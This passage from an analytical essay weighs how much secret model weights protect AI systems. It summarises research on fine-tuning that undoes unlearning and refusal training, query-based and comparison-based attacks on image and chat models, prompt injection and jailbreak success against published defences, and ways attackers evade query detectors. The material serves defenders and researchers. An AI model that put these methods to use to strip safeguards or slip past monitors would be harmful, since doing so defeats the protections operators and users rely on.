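*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared such tampering with attacks that use only text. The researchers applied eight "unlearning" methods to a small open model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. These methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon, and leave the model's other abilities intact. With several saved copies for each method, they had 65 models to attack.

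They measured success with a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 70%. The table gives results for four of the eight methods.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | Best of five text attacks | Best of six tampering attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

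Representation rerouting best balanced removing the knowledge with keeping other abilities. A tester who used only text prompts would have concluded that it worked almost perfectly, but tampering restored nearly all of the original score. TAR resisted tampering best, but only by badly damaging the model's ability to write fluently.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. That is hardly enough material to teach a subject, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights and the unlearning had just made it hard to reach. Che and colleagues also attacked models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, and found all of the training methods vulnerable to tampering.

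The clearest benefit of keeping a language model's weights secret is that it makes the model's safeguards harder to remove. Anyone with a copy of the weights can easily undo refusal training and unlearning, and the copy doesn't include the filters and query limits on the operator's servers. But secrecy gives this protection only if the operator doesn't sell similar access another way, and some companies let customers fine-tune a hidden model through an API. Che and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could jailbreak GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI had never released.

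Tampering is also useful to the defender. A developer can't know which text attacks outsiders will invent, but it can tamper with its own model and see what knowledge that recovers. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five text attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute then contributed another text attack, which most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

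A developer can therefore treat the result of fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what a prompt might extract, but the five exceptions show that it isn't an upper bound. Other kinds of tampering helped Che and colleagues predict a model's worst result under text attacks. When they based the prediction on four attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 with text attacks alone to 0.83 with tampering included. That gain is modest, and every model in the study was derived from the same small model.

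### What an attacker can learn by asking

An attacker who can query a model can recover some of what secrecy hides. The most direct way is to estimate the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, did this by adding random noise to an image, subtracting the same noise from it, and comparing the scores that the classifier gave to the two versions. If F(x) is the score for the label the attacker wants, the estimate from m random noise patterns u₁, …, uₘ is

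∇F(x) ≈ (1/m) · Σ [(F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)) / 2σ] · uᵢ

where σ is a small number that sets the strength of the noise. Suppose σ is 0.001 and the two scores for one pattern are 0.31 and 0.29. The difference of 0.02, divided by 0.002, is 10, so this pattern counts ten times in the sum. If the scores had been the other way round it would have counted minus ten times, and a pattern that made no difference would drop out. The average points roughly in the direction that raises the score.

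Estimating a single gradient by changing one pixel value at a time takes more than half a million queries for a colour image 299 pixels wide and high, which contains 268,203 values. Random patterns change every value at once, and a rough estimate from a few dozen of them is good enough to take a small step. On Inception v3, the attack produced a chosen wrong label for 99.2% of images, with an average of 24,780 queries each. At 100 queries per step, that would be about 248 steps. When the altered image also had to work after rotation by up to 30 degrees, the attack took an average of 3.78 million queries.

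Google Cloud Vision, the commercial service that Ilyas and colleagues attacked, gave them less information. It returned at most ten labels, so the score for an unlikely label was missing, and Google did not explain what the scores meant. The team started with a picture of what they wanted the service to see and gradually turned it into the photograph they wanted to disguise, making sure at every step that the chosen label stayed on the list. LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), the team's short account, calls this the first targeted attack, to their knowledge, on a commercial classifier that reveals only partial scores. It was a demonstration, reported without a success rate.

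Chat services usually return only text, without scores. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, tried asking the model for a score, but this failed. When they asked Qwen, an open vision-language model, how confident it was that a picture contained a dog, its answer was almost always 0, 5 or 95, which is too coarse to show the tiny improvements an attacker looks for.

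Showing the model two versions of the picture and asking which was less likely to contain a dog worked much better. The attack makes a random change to the picture, asks the model to compare the two versions, keeps the change if the model picks the new one, and repeats this up to 1,000 times. The researchers could check Qwen's answers against its real scores. When Qwen wrongly picked the new version, the two scores were nearly equal. It more often wrongly rejected a better version, but that only slows the search.

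The table covers 57 photographs and shows how often this made closed models deny that a photograph contained its main object. The transferred attacks used three public versions of CLIP as surrogates.

| Model | Queries only | Transfer only | Transfer, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% |
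| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Queries barely raised the success rate on GPT-4o mini, where attacks built on the surrogates already worked well, but doubled it on Claude Opus 4. An operator whose model resembles no public one therefore has the most to gain from controlling queries. The attack allowed changes of up to 32 out of 255, twice the limit in the main tests of M-Attack, so the success rates of the two attacks aren't comparable.

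Zhang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way, because they are better at making the comparison. Their Qwen results support this: the attack's success rate rose from 5.3% on the smallest version to 47.4% on the largest. The Claude results don't fit as well, since the small Haiku model was the easiest of the three to fool by queries alone.

The same method works on text. One test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model has to process. On GPT-4o, an attack using only comparisons succeeded 75.0% of the time and one that could read the model's real token probabilities succeeded 76.8% of the time, so withholding the probabilities gave little protection.

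The paper's text reports jailbreak success rates of at least 98% for all the models, but its table lists 40% for Claude Sonnet 4, within a limit of 200 queries. The searches also started from text that earlier researchers had fitted to particular models, so the query counts leave out that earlier work. Some models refuse to make the comparison when the subject is a harmful request, so the attacker gets no information to guide the search.

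### Watching for an attack under construction

These searches send long runs of nearly identical queries, which ordinary customers seldom do, so an operator can watch for them. Chen and colleagues built a detector that stores a compact description of each image a customer sends. For every new image, it calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar ones on record and raises an alarm if that distance is too small. The team set the threshold so that a random stream of ordinary images would trigger the alarm 0.1% of the time.

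If each alarm closes the customer's account, an attacker needs one account per alarm. On that assumption, estimating gradients from labels alone took an average of 325,200 queries and 6,377 accounts for one adversarial image. A method that instead follows the classifier's decision boundary took 14,720 queries and 288 accounts.

An attacker who knows about the detector can disguise the queries and need fewer accounts. The most successful disguise used a network trained to alter each image as much as possible without changing its label. This reduced the number of accounts needed to 97, although the attack worked only 76% of the time. An attack that trained a surrogate on scattered queries needed 82 accounts but worked only 14% of the time.

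An attacker could also avoid setting off any alarms by clearing the detector's record. If the service stores a customer's last 10,000 queries, the attacker can send 10,000 harmless images whenever an alarm is close. Doing this 97 times takes 970,000 queries, which would have cost about $1,500 at Google's 2019 prices, compared with about $20 without a detector. Whether that is too much depends on what the attacker gains from one misread image. The 2023 paper on stateful defences also reported better ways to evade this type of detector.

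The detector misses zero-query attacks, and it also doesn't help against someone who will accept any misread image. The classifier was 92% accurate, so such a person would expect to find a mistake after sending about 13 ordinary pictures.

### Training against borrowed attacks

To cover zero-query attacks, Chen and colleagues combined their detector with Tramèr and colleagues' training method, which adds adversarial examples built on other models to the training data. Those models stay fixed, so the network being trained can't weaken the attacks by curving its own loss and has to classify the examples correctly to do well.

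Tramèr and colleagues also derived a guarantee that a network that resists the attacks it trained on will make a limited number of errors on a future attack, provided that the future attack is not much stronger on average. A defender cannot be sure that future attacks will meet this condition. Their network won the first round of the 2017 contest for defences, and most of the top entries in the final round were built on it. Stronger attacks followed, such as Xie and colleagues' combination of momentum and random resizing.

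Even when the training works, it makes the network worse at classifying unaltered images. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it cut the success rate of a transferred one-step attack on CIFAR-10 from 73.8% to 14.4%. The network then misclassified attacked images no more often than unaltered ones, but its error rate on unaltered images had nearly doubled, from 7.8% to 14.6%. If all errors are equally bad, the training reduces total errors only when more than about 10% of the inputs are attacks.

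PubDef mostly removes this price, as the earlier table shows. It, too, trains on attacks borrowed from public models. At each step it picks a public model at random and adjusts the weights to reduce

ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x̂ᵢ), y)

where x̂ᵢ is the image altered to fool public model i. The defender's main decision is which public models to use. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the way a model was trained mattered most, so for CIFAR-10 they took four: an ordinary model, two hardened in different ways against adversarial examples, and one trained to cope with corrupted pictures. When they left out the one for corrupted pictures, accuracy under attack fell by 31.7 points. When they used all 24 public models instead of four, it rose by about one point, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by about the same amount.

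The model trained against only one attack method, but it was also protected against the others. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% under the worst attack it had trained on and 88.6% under the worst of all 264 attacks. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%. Sitawarin and colleagues infer that transferred attacks resemble each other more than researchers had expected. If separately trained models share faults, a defender can train against attacks built on the same public models that the attacker uses.

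PubDef is also cheaper to train than a conventionally hardened model. Let T be the time that one pass through the data takes in conventional hardening, and N the number of passes. Conventional hardening takes NT, because it has to build new attacks on the changing model throughout. PubDef takes about

16T + 0.2NT

The developer builds the borrowed attacks once, which takes 16T. With 50 passes, PubDef takes 26T in total and conventional hardening takes 50T. A second PubDef model that reuses the same attacks takes another 10T.

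A developer who uses PubDef still has to protect the model in other ways. An attack using 1,000 queries reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 8.8%. Adding random noise raised this to 79.8% but lowered accuracy without an attack to 88.9%. PubDef also relies on attackers using public models instead of training their own. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker could collect suitable images, pay people to label them, and train a private surrogate.

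### Ready-made and adapted attacks

Researchers have mostly tested defences for language models against attacks that were not designed to beat them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying prompts from an existing collection or running a standard search. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, set no tight limit on computing, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

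One defence, which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in documents, let through 2% of ready-made attacks and 96% of adapted ones. For two others that rely on careful prompting, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from as low as 1% to over 95%. A filter called PIGuard did better than most, but the adapted attack still got past it 71% of the time. More than 500 people also competed to break some of the defences. In a selected set of tests, at least one person succeeded in every test, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

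For someone attacking a language model by prompt, being able to try again appears to matter more than seeing the weights. Against one defence, a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, and a program that learned from trial and error succeeded 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues regard gradient attacks on language models as still unreliable and generally recommend searching over ordinary text instead. For images, by contrast, the gradient is the best tool. Some of the searches did receive a filter's confidence score after each try, though, and the operator of a commercial filter can hide that score.

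Tests of a defence called MELON provide a rare measurement of how much a secret design helps. MELON runs the model a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. It therefore depends on the attacker not knowing about the dummy task. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they didn't know how MELON worked and 95% of the time when they did. Secrecy significantly improved the defender's chance of stopping an attack, from 5% to 24%, but the defence was still poor.

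An attacker who can't practise on the target, or on a good copy of it, has to use ready-made attacks, which mostly failed in these results. A developer that hides its model and gives strangers very few tries can therefore expect to stop a large share of their attacks. But hiding the weights doesn't limit the number of tries. A paying customer of a chat service can try as many times as the operator allows without having the weights, which is close to the position of the people in the contest.

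The low success rates for ready-made attacks may also make the defences look stronger than they are, because several had trained on collections of known attacks. The tests of ready-made attacks didn't cover new prompts that an attacker keeps private until using them.

### How long secrecy lasts

Once someone has copied a model's weights, the developer can't make them secret again. If the weights leak, a conventionally hardened classifier loses some of its accuracy under attack, while a PubDef model loses all of it.

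A developer choosing between them has to guess how long the secret will hold. Suppose that the hardened CIFAR-10 model keeps 68.8% accuracy under attack before a leak and, say, 50% afterwards, while PubDef keeps 88.6% before and nothing afterwards. If q is the share of the model's working life that comes after the leak, PubDef does better under attack as long as

88.6 × (1 − q) > 68.8 × (1 − q) + 50 × q

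which means that q must be below about 28%. For a model that a company replaces every year, the weights would have to stay secret for at least the first eight and a half months. The 50% is only an illustration, and the sum leaves out PubDef's higher accuracy when nobody is attacking.

Weights are especially hard to keep secret when the developer ships the model to users, who can take the product apart and read them. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend PubDef only where the developer can keep the weights secret.

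Attackers can also copy a model through its answers. Chen and colleagues concede that their detector is no longer effective if someone extracts the weights this way. The attacker may not need an accurate copy, as Papernot and colleagues found with their surrogate for MetaMind's digit classifier. Copying is harder to detect than a search around one image because the queries can all be different. An earlier detector, PRADA, looked for an unnatural pattern in the distances between a customer's queries, but Chen and colleagues note that an attacker can add dummy queries to make the pattern look natural.

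Secrecy can also stop protecting a model without any leak, if somebody publishes a similar one. Zhang and colleagues were surprised by how well attacks built on CLIP worked on OpenAI's models, and suggest that the part of those models that processes images closely resembles public versions of CLIP. If they are right, hiding the rest of the weights did little to prevent these misreadings. A defence such as PubDef faces the same problem over time, because every new public model is a surrogate it didn't train on.

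Hiding the weights prevents attackers from tampering with the model, but this protection only helps until an open model has the same dangerous abilities. Attackers can then fine-tune the open model instead, whether or not it shares the hidden model's faults.
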